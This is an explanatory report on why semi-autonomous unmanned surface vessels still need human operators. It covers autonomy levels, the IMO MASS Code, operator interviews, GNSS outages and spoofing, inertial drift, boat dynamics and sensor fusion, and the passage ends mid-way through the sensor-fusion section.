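# Human oversight of semi-autonomous unmanned surface vehicles: why operators are still needed and what they must do

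## Semi-autonomous surface vehicles and the people who supervise them

An unmanned surface vehicle (USV) is a boat or ship that operates with no one aboard. Scientists use small ones to sample lakes and map riverbeds. Survey companies, port authorities and rescue services run larger and faster boats for charting, patrol and search. Navies use USVs for surveillance and mine-hunting, and a few shipping companies are trying out cargo ships that need little or no crew. USVs range from boats about a metre long, which a few people can carry to the shore, to vessels the length of a ship.

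Most of these craft follow routes by themselves while a person elsewhere watches and can step in, an arrangement called supervised autonomy. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) reports that the shipping industry's focus has shifted from ships with nobody in charge to a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations. Kei, a vice president at the ship certification society ABS, describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people, aboard or ashore.

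A remote operator supervises the vessel. On larger projects, operators work in a remote operations centre, a room, usually on shore, from which they monitor and control one or more vessels. Operators of small boats often stand on the bank with a laptop or a handheld controller instead. In either case, the operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the vessel, understanding it, and foreseeing what will happen next. For example, the operator must spot a ferry on the screen and realise that it is about to leave its berth and cross the boat's track. At sea, both the operator and the software must also follow the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions, which set out which vessel gives way and how. For instance, when two motor vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep clear.

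### One mission through the control loop

Mamani, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *High-Resolution Water Sampling via a Solar-Powered Autonomous Surface Vehicle*, describe a 105 kg catamaran that carries 72 syringes for water samples. On 6 July 2025 they sent it to eight points on Achocalla Lagoon, near La Paz in Bolivia. Larger vessels repeat much the same cycle of sensing, positioning, planning, steering and reporting.

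The vehicle sensed its surroundings with a laser scanner that swept a full circle out to 12 metres and a forward-facing depth camera. In trials, the camera reliably detected objects between half a metre and 10 metres away. If the camera detected anything in the corridor ahead that was nearer than a fixed distance, the software treated it as an obstacle and looked for another path.

For positioning, the boat combines a satellite receiver, accurate to centimetres with the help of correction signals, and an inertial unit, which measures the boat's own motion and heading. An extended Kalman filter merges the two. It first predicts the boat's state from the inertial data and then corrects the prediction with the satellite fix:

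x⁺ = x⁻ + K(z − h(x⁻))

Here x⁻ is the predicted state, z is the satellite measurement, and h(x⁻) is the measurement expected from the predicted state. K is a weight that increases as the satellite fix becomes more reliable relative to the prediction.

Before launching the boat, the team built a map from satellite images and marked the shoreline and dense vegetation as fixed obstacles. A search algorithm, Hybrid-A*, looks for a route on this map. It considers heading as well as position because a boat cannot turn on the spot. The algorithm balances keeping away from obstacles against avoiding sharp curves and abrupt changes of heading.

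The resulting command to the motors consists of a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. With two thrusters a distance B apart, the software sets the left one to v − ωB/2 and the right one to v + ωB/2, so the boat turns left when the right thruster drives harder. The thrusters cannot push the boat sideways. Engineers call such a vessel underactuated because it has fewer independent controls than directions of motion.

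Finally, a radio link connects the operator to the vehicle. It carries position, mission status and motor feedback to a ground station, and commands from a joystick or an emergency stop back to the vehicle.

The boat followed its route with an average position error of 4.6 cm and a largest deviation of 12 cm. Mamani and colleagues call it fully autonomous, which is fair enough for steering in this lagoon, whose edges were already mapped. But they also built a joystick and an emergency stop, and they found that manual control was reliable only up to 66.8 metres, although the radio is specified for 10 kilometres. An operator therefore had to stay within that shorter range for the safeguard to work.

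### Four modes of control

Under direct remote control, a person steers the craft and sets its speed more or less continuously. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) repeats a distinction from the US standards institute NIST, which uses "remote control" only when the operator sees the craft directly and "teleoperation" when the operator works through cameras and other sensors. Operators in the two cases may give the same commands, but they base them on different information.

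In waypoint following, the operator marks points on a chart and the software steers from one to the next, usually along straight lines. In a common variant, the operator outlines an area and the software fills it with survey lines. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Current Usability Methods Viable for Unmanned Surface Vehicles?*, asked engineers and users in China about the systems they work with. All five organisations in the study offered both waypoints and manual control, and some also offered functions for guarding a target or keeping several boats in formation.

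Station-keeping means holding the vessel close to one position despite wind, waves and current. This is awkward for an underactuated boat, which has to turn and drive back when it drifts sideways. Peng and colleagues do not include station-keeping among the functions they list for the five organisations, and their interviewees described holding position by hand.

Autonomous collision avoidance changes the route when something is in the way. It normally runs on top of waypoint following, so the boat is in both modes at once. The term covers very different abilities. The lagoon boat reacts to any object that comes too near. A vessel in a shipping lane has to recognise another ship, judge who must give way under the COLREGs, and act early enough for the other crew to understand what it is doing. Showing that a boat can avoid nearby objects therefore does not show that it can handle encounters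 with other ships in a shipping lane.

A single vessel switches among these modes during a mission. On an algae survey that Peng and colleagues observed, the operator first drove the boat by hand along the water's edge because the map was out of date, then checked a spiral of waypoints, then handed control to the software. One offshore team in the study runs planned routes in open water and steers manually when leaving and entering port. Two of the three observed missions relied on manual steering during the survey itself, one to search for hidden pipes two metres from a riverbank and the other to survey a channel after construction work. Manual driving is also common on water-sampling craft. Five of the nine earlier vessels that Mamani and colleagues tabulate combine manual driving with waypoint following.

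### Degrees of autonomy

In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defined four degrees of autonomy for what it calls maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). In the version that the National Academies reprint, they are, in substance:

1. Seafarers aboard operate the ship, with some automated processes and decision support.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, and seafarers are aboard.
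3. People elsewhere control the ship, and no seafarers are aboard.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The scale was part of a review of existing treaties, which IMO's *Autonomous shipping* dates to 2021, and whether anyone was aboard mattered a good deal for that review. The scale works less well for describing a boat because it mixes where the people are with who makes the decisions. A USV following a waypoint route while an operator watches has no one aboard and no one steering, so it falls between the third and fourth degrees. If the operator takes over with the joystick, it is clearly in the third. IMO recognised that one ship could operate at several degrees during a single voyage.

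A British industry code of practice, which the National Academies summarise, has six levels, from "manned" to "autonomous", and allows different functions on the same vessel to be at different levels at the same time. A boat might navigate at the "monitored" level, where the software decides and reports, while a person works its sampling gear directly.

Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean raises a further objection, about the difficulty of the job, in *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018), edited by Lee and Rødseth. He observes that a thermostat is arguably fully autonomous, since it keeps a room warm with no human help, but nobody would call it sophisticated. He therefore wants any description of ship autonomy to state how complex the operation is, how much of it the software does, and which people are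 present or on call. He writes that a ship may be virtually fully autonomous in calm weather on the deep sea but may need direct remote control in confined waters and heavy traffic.

IMO has since moved the same way. In May 2026 it adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The shipping news site gCaptain reported that the Code covers the four degrees, but its chapter of definitions omits them and instead defines "modes of operation", which are autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board. The mode may change between phases of a voyage, and for each mode the ship's documents should identify which functions are autonomous, who or what supervises them, and from where. The Code is voluntary for now; IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* gives January 2032 as the planned start of a mandatory version. The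 Code is written for cargo ships and excludes warships. IMO invites governments to apply it to vessels under 500 gross tonnage only "as far as practicable", so it has little effect on the small survey boats that supply much of the evidence about operators.

### What the claim about full autonomy amounts to

Peng and colleagues begin from the premise that "full autonomy is not achievable in all scenarios". This means that full autonomy fails in at least some scenarios, so one kind of water where the software cannot cope is enough to support the premise. A careless reader could take it to mean that full autonomy is not achievable in any scenario. One long ocean passage without intervention is enough to refute that stronger claim, but it does not refute the premise.

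The modest claim can hardly be false, because some storm or tangle of fishing nets will defeat any vessel, including a crewed one. It becomes worth testing once it is limited to a particular function and set of conditions. The range of conditions (waters, weather, traffic, communications) in which an autonomous function is designed to work is called its operational design domain. Rødseth took the idea from a standard for self-driving cars and divided the domain into one part for the software and another exclusively for the operator. Conditions outside both parts require a fallback state, a more cautious mode that the designers define in advance. On this view, a ship that hands control to its operator in a crowded strait is working as its designers intended.

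The MASS Code gives individual functions their own domains. A boat can therefore be inside the domain of its route-following function but outside that of its collision avoidance function, as when weeds choke a correctly charted channel. An analysis of each reported failure should identify which function left its domain and what the operator then did that the software could not.

Limits set by cost or law are easily mistaken for technical ones. Some boats lose their position because their owners did not pay for a backup to satellite navigation. On the legal side, NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which cites the draft text, questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice under the Code. That doubt may well be right, but a rule that a person must be able to intervene reflects what regulators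 will accept and is weak evidence about what the software can do.

### The interview study by Peng and colleagues

Much of the detailed testimony about what USV operators do comes from interviews by Peng and colleagues. From April to June 2024, they followed engineers at one USV company through planning and field work, and used what they learned to write their interview questions. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they interviewed nine people: three control engineers, four solution architects (who supply the algorithms and coordinate projects) and two university users. The interviewees had 4.83 years of experience on average. Peng and colleagues link them to five organisations, two working on inland waters and three near the coast. The median interview lasted 48 minutes.

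The researchers also spent 48 hours in the field observing three missions, one of each type: the algae survey in August 2024, the pipe inspection in February 2025 and the post-construction survey in May 2025. Several companies refused them access, citing confidentiality. The researchers took handwritten notes and recorded no video, and the operators knew someone was watching.

Interviews are a good way to establish that something happens and how. If an engineer describes a boat circling in patchy weed until someone takes over, and others in the trade recognise the problem, the problem exists and a designer can learn from the details. Interviews are also about the only way to find out why an operator distrusts a chart or prefers the joystick.

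The interviews cannot be used to estimate rates. Seven of the nine engineers disliked the on-screen steering dials, which is a reason to examine the dials but not an estimate of what operators in general think. More importantly for the question of autonomy, Peng and colleagues studied usability, especially for beginners, and did not measure how many hours the boats ran without help. Without total operating hours, a list of interventions cannot show whether people step in every ten minutes or twice a season. The sample also overrepresents problems, because the interviewers asked about the most common ones and engineers remember the days when something went wrong.

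The paper acknowledges its small sample, its reliance on self-report and its restriction to inland and nearshore waters. It also acknowledges that the study did not fully account for weather, currents or visibility. The paper gives the third mission two different names and attributes one quotation to an "E-Wang" who is missing from the list of participants. These slips don't affect the main findings, but the paper's exact figures deserve some caution, particularly where a single engineer is the only source.

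## Errors in charts, position and vessel motion

A waypoint route is a list of coordinates joined by straight lines. The boat stays clear of the bank only if the bank is where the chart puts it, the boat is where its receiver puts it, and the motors can hold the boat to the line. In the worst case the three errors add up, so a planner needs a clearance of at least

c = e_chart + e_position + e_tracking

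On Achocalla Lagoon, the errors in position and vessel motion were on the order of centimetres. Chart error is often much larger. Peng and colleagues write that waypoint navigation needs a chart accurate to less than a metre, or even to centimetres, and that such charts seldom exist for changing waters. That requirement is about right for the pipe inspection, 2 metres from the bank, but too strict for the open sea, where a boat can pass a reef with hundreds of metres to spare.

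### Charts that go out of date

One control engineer told Peng and colleagues that river edges move by 15 to 20 metres between the flood and dry seasons, and that most electronic maps use data from a single season. The channel in the pipe inspection averaged 10 metres across. If a planner draws a route 2 metres off the bank on a flood-season map, that route may lie on dry ground a few months later.

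The interviewees described coastal tides of more than 2 metres. On a foreshore that rises 1 metre in every 20, a 2-metre tide moves the waterline by 40 metres. Tides are predictable, so software can calculate the waterline's position at a given hour from a tide table and a survey of the seabed. River floods are harder to predict because they depend on rain and dams upstream.

Temporary obstacles are a different problem because they appear after the map is made. Two engineers said that maps often omit fishing nets and temporarily closed waterways, and that they rely on what they can see from the bank. On urban rivers, they also follow the boat in a kayak. Although a good enough camera might detect a net, someone still has to receive the maritime authority's closure orders and change the mission, because a newly closed waterway looks the same as an open one.

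The type of map matters too. The inland companies generally use ordinary navigation maps, while the offshore ones use electronic navigational charts, which include surveyed depths and fixed hazards such as reefs. One solution architect warned against general services such as Google Maps and its Chinese counterpart Gaode, which focus on roads. Even the professional charts lag behind actual conditions in tidal areas, and one engineer treats every map as a historical reference. Only two or three interviewees raised each of these problems, but river flooding and fishing nets are common enough that the small number is little reason for doubt.

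### Losing the satellites

GNSS, the general name for satellite positioning systems such as GPS and BeiDou, gives a boat its position from the travel times of radio signals. Interviewees reported losing it in remote areas with weak coverage, under metal bridges, and along muddy, salty coasts. Steel bridges block the signal, but the causes in the other two settings are less clear. GPS and BeiDou cover the whole globe, so "weak coverage" may mean that hills hid part of the sky or that the boat lost its correction signals. The interviewee whose team often lost position on the mudflats of the Yellow Sea blamed electromagnetic interference or multipath, in which a signal bounces off a surface on its way to the antenna and so takes longer to arrive.

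Most operators wait for the boat to move into better reception and rely on the hull to withstand a minor collision in the meantime. The Yellow Sea team steers manually towards stronger signals. The interviewee called this "temporary and unreliable" and said it adds to the collision risk. For precise surveys, the team also sends a crewed mothership alongside, partly as a moving reference station for satellite corrections. A 40-metre mothership costs 15,000 to 20,000 yuan a day.

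The usual technical remedy is an inertial navigation system. Only 3 of the 25 vehicles that Peng and colleagues counted had one, and these were mostly one company's premium models. The interviewees blamed the cost. Basic inertial units are cheap and common, and the lagoon boat had one, but a unit good enough to navigate by without satellite signals is expensive.

### How inertial navigation bridges a gap

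An inertial system contains gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration. Starting from the last good satellite fix, the computer adds up the rotations to track the boat's heading and tilt. It uses the tilt to remove the effect of gravity from the accelerometer readings, then integrates the remaining acceleration once to get velocity and again to get position. None of this needs an outside signal, so a bridge or a jammer cannot interrupt it. The *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (2026) explains that other sensors are used to limit drift in these estimates.

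The drift comes from integrating acceleration to get velocity and position. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant b, then after t seconds the velocity is wrong by bt and the position by ½bt². USAFA ECE's *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a set of course notes from the US Air Force Academy, uses a bias of 0.02 m/s² as an example. The resulting position error is 1 metre after 10 seconds and 36 metres after a minute.

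A gyroscope error affects position less directly. A constant bias β makes the computed tilt wrong by βt after time t, so the computer subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction. This leaves a false horizontal acceleration of gβt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Integrating that twice gives a position error of gβt³/6, which starts small and then grows faster than the accelerometer error.

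*What is an INS*, by the sensor maker VectorNav, lists typical biases for four grades of sensor. The position errors below follow from those biases and the two formulas.

| Grade | Accelerometer bias (thousandths of g) | Gyroscope bias (degrees per hour) | Accelerometer error after 10 s | Accelerometer error after 60 s | Gyroscope error after 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 10 | 100 | 4.9 m | 177 m | 171 m |
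| Industrial | 1 | 10 | 0.5 m | 18 m | 17 m |
| Tactical | 0.1 | 1 | 5 cm | 1.8 m | 1.7 m |
| Navigation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 cm | 18 cm | 2 cm |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because the boat's Kalman filter can estimate the biases and subtract them while the satellites are in view. Drift during the outage then comes only from random noise and any change in the biases since they were last estimated. The figures are still roughly the right size. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, found that an example system built from small, cheap sensors was off by more than 150 metres on average after 60 seconds. Adding magnetometers, which measure the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, cut that to around 5 metres. Sensors have improved since then.

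The length of the outage depends on the boat's speed as well as on the obstacle. A boat doing 10 knots passes under a 30-metre-wide bridge in about 6 seconds, and an industrial-grade accelerometer drifts less than 20 cm in that time. The pipe inspection boat, moving at about half a metre per second, would take a minute to pass under the same bridge. With the same sensor, its estimated position could be wrong by 18 metres, in a channel 10 metres wide. Slow, precise work close to the bank therefore needs better inertial sensors than a fast transit does, yet the smallest and cheapest boats often do this work.

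According to *Fine-structure Raman interferometry with metastable barium for magnetically resilient inertial sensing* (2026), over hours the error from an accelerometer bias stops growing and oscillates, and gyroscope bias becomes the main source of error. The oscillation has a period of about 84 minutes. One degree along the Earth's surface is about 111 kilometres, so a gyroscope bias of 0.01 degrees per hour, the lowest in the table, shifts the computed position by roughly 1.1 kilometres for each hour without a fix. None of the inertial systems listed is accurate enough on its own to navigate a boat across a sea and into harbour.

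A Doppler log measures speed directly by bouncing sound off the bottom, so its errors are integrated only once to get position. An electromagnetic log measures speed through the water, so it misses any current that carries the boat along. *Design and Experimental Validation of an Autonomous USV for Sensor Fusion-Based Navigation* (Cohen-Salmon and Klein, 2025) describes a low-cost boat built so that researchers could test combinations of such sensors at sea. It carries both kinds of log, inertial sensors and a precise satellite receiver as a reference.

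Where banks or other fixed objects are in range, a boat can use a laser scanner to help work out its position without satellites. In *Variable-Resolution Virtual Maps for Autonomous Exploration with Unmanned Surface Vehicles (USVs)* (2026), a small boat explored an area about 100 metres long and 50 metres wide. It worked out its position from laser and inertial data and planned where to explore next. The team used satellite positions only afterwards, to measure the errors. An operator still steered the boat by radio along the planned paths, because dense water plants and fallen timber made it unsafe to leave the boat alone. On open water there is little for a laser scanner to measure. In *AUSLUN* (2026), a hovering drone with cameras and a laser rangefinder guided a boat instead, in a sea trial off Yas Island, Abu Dhabi. The team deliberately triggered a recovery phase during the mission,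 and the drone found the boat again and resumed guiding it.

### Jamming and spoofing

Bridges and mudflats block satellite signals, and people also interfere with them deliberately. Jamming drowns the signal in noise. In spoofing, a transmitter imitates the satellites. The Nautical Institute's *Taking action* explains that the receiver then goes on displaying a position that may be wrong by a large margin. Spoofing is worse for an unattended boat because the false fix looks normal, and the Kalman filter will blend it into the estimate like any other. When a jammer cuts off the signal, the software can detect the missing fix and slow down or switch to inertial navigation.

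Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, measured how widespread spoofing is using data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transponder that broadcasts a vessel's identity, position and course. AIS sends out whatever position the ship's receiver has computed, so a spoofed ship broadcasts a false one. The team collected reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged a vessel when its reported position was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was more than 5 kilometres from where its previous motion would have taken it. They then looked for places where many unrelated ships showed the same fault at the same time, which rules out a single broken transponder as the cause.

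They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 with strong evidence of spoofing. The hotspots included the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean, the Baltic and the Strait of Hormuz. One was in the part of the Red Sea where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025, five months after the same false tracks had appeared there. Five were on inland rivers in China, where Peng and colleagues interviewed their engineers.

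In all, 2,663 vessels, about 0.7% of the total, had at least one sustained episode, and the median episode lasted 40 minutes. Neither number transfers directly to small USVs. The method discards episodes shorter than 30 minutes, which pushes the median up. It also misses displacements under 5 kilometres. A false shift of only 50 metres, harmless to a tanker in open water, could put a survey boat on the rocks. Raymaker and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound for these reasons. By the formulas for long outages, a boat relying on inertial sensors for 40 minutes would be several hundred metres out, even if the sensors were navigation-grade.

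During the war with Iran in 2026, GNSS interference affected roughly 1,100 ships in the Gulf, and their reported positions jumped to airports and even to a nuclear power plant, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*. These false positions appeared on other ships' charts. Todd Humphreys, quoted in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), called the result "just chaos on your electronic chart display". A USV that uses AIS to track traffic can therefore receive wrong positions for nearby ships even when its own GNSS receiver works perfectly. The shipping association BIMCO reports in its *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026) that attackers have also broadcast fake ships near a vessel's course to make it turn, and it tells crews to put visual and radar observation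 first.

In October 2026 the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told the whole maritime sector to plan for working without GNSS. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) quotes the agency's guidance note, which lists the Black Sea, the Baltic, the Gulf and parts of East Asia as areas with many more reports of interference. Many alternatives to GNSS are unlikely to be available at scale soon, so the agency asks people to keep up their other navigation skills.

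The British chart publisher Admiralty (2025) advises officers aboard crewed ships to take fixes on buoys and landmarks, compare the radar picture with the chart, compare the GNSS position with one worked out from course and speed, and check the charted depth against the echo sounder. Software can do most of this if the boat has the sensors. The Kalman filter already compares each fix with a predicted position and can reject the fix when the gap is too large. This easily catches a sudden jump of 5 kilometres, but a false position that moves away from the true one at walking pace is much harder to detect, because it can stay inside the margin that the filter must allow for ordinary drift. The depth check helps less on a survey, since the boat is often sent because the charted depths are in doubt. A small river boat may have no radar, and then the best check is a person on the bank who can see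 where the boat is.

### The equation of motion

Even with a perfect chart and position, the boat still has to follow the line. Engineers usually describe its motion on the surface with three quantities: forward speed u (surge), sideways speed v (sway) and turning rate r (yaw). Together they form the vector ν = (u, v, r). In its standard form, the manoeuvring equation is

Mν̇ + C(ν_r)ν_r + D(ν_r)ν_r = τ + τ_wind + τ_wave

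where ν̇ is the rate of change of ν, and ν_r = ν − ν_c is the boat's velocity relative to the water, which itself moves with the current ν_c. Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, use the same model but merge C and D into one matrix and the wind and wave loads into one term.

- M is the boat's inertia. It includes "added mass", because a boat that speeds up must also speed up some of the water around it. One of Jiang and colleagues' boats has a mass of 22 kg and an added mass of another 22 kg, so it responds to a push as if it weighed 44 kg.
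- C holds the effects that appear when the boat moves and turns at once. In a turn, the boat's forward momentum carries it outwards, and it skids.
- D is drag.
- τ holds the forces and the turning moment from the motors and rudder.
- τ_wind and τ_wave are the loads from wind and waves. The current has no term of its own on the right-hand side. It acts through ν_r, as drag that pulls the boat along with the water.

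To use the equation, someone has to find its coefficients for the particular hull. Klinger, Bertaska and colleagues (2017), in *Control of an Unmanned Surface Vehicle with Uncertain Displacement and Drag*, ran a 4.3-metre catamaran at set throttles and through zigzags, then adjusted the coefficients by hand until a simulation matched. At first the simulated boat could not pull out of a turn, so they divided one of the terms in C by 200. They left out wind and waves because they tested in sheltered, calm water. Adding a 26 kg load to the 220 kg vessel lowered its top speed from 2.8 to 2.5 metres per second. A model fitted in calm water with one load is therefore somewhat wrong when the load or weather changes, and sensor feedback has to correct for the error.

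### Why the boat cannot move sideways

The catamaran has one waterjet in each hull, both pointing straight back. With port thrust T_p, starboard thrust T_s and the hulls a distance B apart, the control vector is

τ = (T_p + T_s, 0, (T_p − T_s)B/2)

The first entry is the force that pushes the boat forward, and the third is the moment that turns it. The second, the sideways force, is zero whatever the operator or the software does.

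The sideways part of the equation shows what this means in practice. Write m_u and m_v for the mass plus added mass in the forward and sideways directions, d for the sideways drag coefficient and Y for the sideways push of wind and waves. In simplified form, with all speeds relative to the water,

m_v v̇ = −m_u ur − dv + Y

The thrusters affect this equation only through the product ur, so the boat can influence its sideways motion a little by moving forward and turning. When the boat stops, u is zero and the thrusters lose that influence. The boat then drifts sideways through the water at a speed of Y/d, and the current also carries it. A sideways current of 0.2 metres per second moves it 12 metres in a minute.

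On the surface, a typical boat has three motions (surge, sway and yaw) but only two independent controls, either two fixed thrusters or a propeller and a rudder. A rudder produces some sideways force, but it also turns the boat, so the operator cannot command one without the other. A boat with three independent controls in the horizontal plane could move sideways at will. Peng and colleagues instead count six degrees of freedom, adding heave, roll and pitch, against three controls, which appear to be propulsion, rudder angle and ballast. That count is true of some boats, but it is the wrong one for explaining drift, because buoyancy controls heave, roll and pitch well enough for most purposes and ballast does not push a boat sideways.

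Their comparison with ground robots, which they call fully actuated, can also mislead. A car also has only two controls for the same three motions and cannot drive sideways. Unlike a vessel, though, a parked car stays put in a crosswind because its tyres grip the road.

### Turning circles and sudden turns

A boat moving at speed V and turning at a steady rate ω follows a circle of radius

R = V/ω

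with ω in radians per second. At 10 knots, or 5.1 metres per second, and 10 degrees per second, or 0.175 radians per second, the radius is about 29 metres. A U-turn therefore needs nearly 60 metres of width and takes 18 seconds. Halving the speed at the same turning rate halves the radius, which is why Klinger and colleagues programmed their catamaran to slow down whenever its heading was far from the one it wanted.

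The formula describes a steady turn in still water. A real boat takes time to begin turning and covers extra distance as it does. A current of 1 metre per second would also carry it 18 metres during that U-turn. Route-planning software has to round off corners to allow for these effects. One interviewee said his boats may stray 15 metres from the line at 10 knots, or 20 metres at 12 knots, before they correct, because braking and accelerating again wastes battery power. That is sensible offshore, but on a river it would use up the whole clearance.

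At higher speeds the operator has to prepare for a turn. At one nearshore company, changing course abruptly from 30 knots means cutting power to 40%, putting the rudder over and gradually restoring power. Peng and colleagues report that this takes about 15 seconds, compared with less than 2 for a similar manoeuvre in a road vehicle. A boat that held 30 knots (15.4 metres per second) would travel about 230 metres in that time. The actual distance is shorter because the boat slows down, but it is still long compared with the width of most rivers.

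### Holding position and docking

Skilled operators at the same company can keep a boat within a 5-metre radius by hand. The paper does not give the wind or current, which both strongly affect how hard this is. In the 0.2 metre-per-second current from the earlier example, an uncorrected boat starting at the centre would drift out of the circle after 25 seconds.

Docking combines all these difficulties. As the boat slows, it loses what little control it had over sideways motion, while the wind pushes as hard as before. The quay leaves no room for another loop. Interviewees said operators usually dock with a series of controlled bumps, judging how hard a bump the boat can take while fenders absorb the energy. One of them, S-Chen, said the best algorithms in the industry could not yet dock precisely in complex conditions. He added that companies have not made precise docking a priority because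 the boats tolerate knocks. Manual docking on these boats is therefore weak evidence that automatic docking is infeasible.

A thruster that can swivel, or an extra one mounted across the hull, supplies the sideways force that was zero in the control vector. The software can then push directly against wind and current while the boat holds its heading. Offshore ships with such thrusters have held position automatically for decades, a technique called dynamic positioning. The thrusters add cost, weight and power use, which is a good reason to leave them off a small survey boat but isn't evidence of a limit in control software.

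Automatic docking has also worked in trials. In December 2018 the Finnish car ferry Falco, which has swivelling thrusters, docked by itself in a public demonstration. *Drone Carrier* (2025) describes a test that was harder in one respect, because the researchers removed every GPS antenna from their equipment. A third party supervised the trial, which took place off Yas Island in an area of 3 square kilometres, with one target vessel and seven others as distractions. A camera on shore, then a camera on the boat and finally radar supplied the heading towards the target. The control software steered by varying the speed of two motors, and this was enough for the boat to reach the target and attach itself with a docking device. However, latching on to another vessel is easier than coming to rest alongside a quay, and a harbour operator would want to know how often the method works in a strong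 crosswind.

### Controllers that adapt

The coefficients of the motion equation change with load and hull, so researchers have built controllers that adjust themselves. Klinger and colleagues' catamaran was meant to launch and recover an underwater robot, which would suddenly change the catamaran's weight and drag. They added a speed controller that corrected its drag estimates during the run. In field trials it handled large, sudden changes in load well, while heading control hardly needed such correction.

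Jiang and colleagues trained one controller for many boats. In simulation, they widely varied the boats' mass, drag and thruster strength. They first trained a neural network that received these values, then a second one that had to infer them from how the boat had responded to recent commands. Training took about 30 minutes on a single graphics card. They then tested the controller, without retraining, on two real boats weighing 22 kg and 5 kg. Each had to follow a rectangle with rounded corners at 0.6 metres per second.

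The adaptive controller's average position error was 4.0 cm on both boats. A conventional controller tuned separately for each boat had errors of 4.6 and 4.1 cm, and a learned controller that could not adapt had errors of 5.6 and 9.5 cm. The adaptive controller is therefore only slightly more accurate than a carefully tuned one, but it removes the need to measure and tune each new boat.

This is a strong result for tracking in gentle conditions, but it does not address most of the interviewees' complaints. Both boats can push sideways, so the experiment does not test underactuation. The team trained the controller for currents up to 0.2 metres per second and for wind and wave forces up to 10% of what the thrusters can produce. They measured the error against the boats' own position estimates, from precise satellite receivers and inertial units, so the 4 cm excludes any error in those estimates.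 They also note that their model leaves out planing, when a fast hull rises and skims over the water, and strong heaving, rolling and pitching. The 30-knot boats that need 15 seconds for a sharp turn travel about 25 times as fast as the boats in this test.

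## Detecting and interpreting what is on the water

A boat that holds its line to within 4 centimetres will still hit a log floating across that line unless its software can pick out the log from the water. Boats detect what is around them with radar, laser scanners (lidar), cameras and AIS receivers, but small boats often carry only one or two of these.

### What each sensor measures

*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares these sensors. In the table, resolution is the smallest separation at which a sensor can distinguish two objects.

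| Sensor | Resolution in distance | Resolution in bearing | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-band radar (2–4 GHz) | 10–30 m | 1–2.3° | Long |
| X-band radar (8–12 GHz) | 1–15 m | 0.5–1° | Long |
| Millimetre-wave radar | 0.1–2 m | 1–3° | Short |
| Lidar | About 2 cm | 0.01–0.05° | Short to medium |
| Visible-light camera | No direct measurement | Depends on pixels and lens | Medium |
| Thermal camera | No direct measurement | Depends on pixels and lens | Medium |

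Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so it works in the dark, but its picture becomes coarser with distance. A beam θ radians wide covers a width of Rθ at distance R. At one nautical mile, a one-degree beam is 32 metres wide, and two boats side by side within that width merge into a single echo. At five nautical miles, the width is 162 metres.

Waves also return echoes, called sea clutter. Radar software suppresses weak, flickering echoes to clear the screen, so it may also hide a swimmer, a kayak or a low fibreglass hull, whose echoes can be just as weak. A fishing net at the surface returns almost nothing. S-band radar works better in rain, while X-band radar is better at picking out small boats and buoys. Heavy rain and snow weaken X-band signals, but fog has little effect on them, so Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that X-band radar fails in poor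 visibility.

Lidar does the same with laser light and produces a precise three-dimensional outline, but only close by. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts its usual working range at 100 to 200 metres. A boat doing 30 knots covers that in 6.5 to 13 seconds, but an abrupt change of course at that speed takes 15 seconds. Water absorbs most of the laser light or reflects it away from the scanner, so most returns come from solid objects. This helps the software tell a real bank from its reflection. Waves still produce stray points, and rain, snow and haze shorten the range.

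Cameras supply the colour and shape needed to tell a buoy from a boat. They do not measure distance directly, and distant objects shrink to a few pixels. An object of width W at distance D covers about

p = fW/D

pixels, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, f is about 1,660. A swimmer's head 25 cm across then covers 4 pixels at 100 metres. Glare, darkness, rain and haze make those few pixels harder to distinguish from the water. Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light and so work at night, but their images are coarser, and a warm background or heavy rain can hide an object.

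AIS reports arrive from long range in almost any weather, with positions accurate to about 10 metres when satellite positioning works. They cover only vessels that carry a transponder and leave it switched on, so swimmers, logs, nets and many small boats do not appear in them.

### Combining detections into tracks

No single sensor supplies identity, accurate position and appearance together, so software combines them. The NavEYE system developed by Liu and colleagues first matches AIS reports to radar targets. For each possible pair, it takes the differences in latitude, longitude, speed and course, collects them in a vector Δ, and calculates

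D = √(Δᵀ S⁻¹ Δ)

The matrix S holds the expected variance of each difference, so the formula measures every difference against its usual error. If the two latitudes are 60 metres apart when 30 is typical, the speeds differ by 1 knot when half a knot is typical, and everything else agrees, then D = √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The system rejects pairs whose D is above a set threshold, then chooses the one-to-one matching with the lowest total D.

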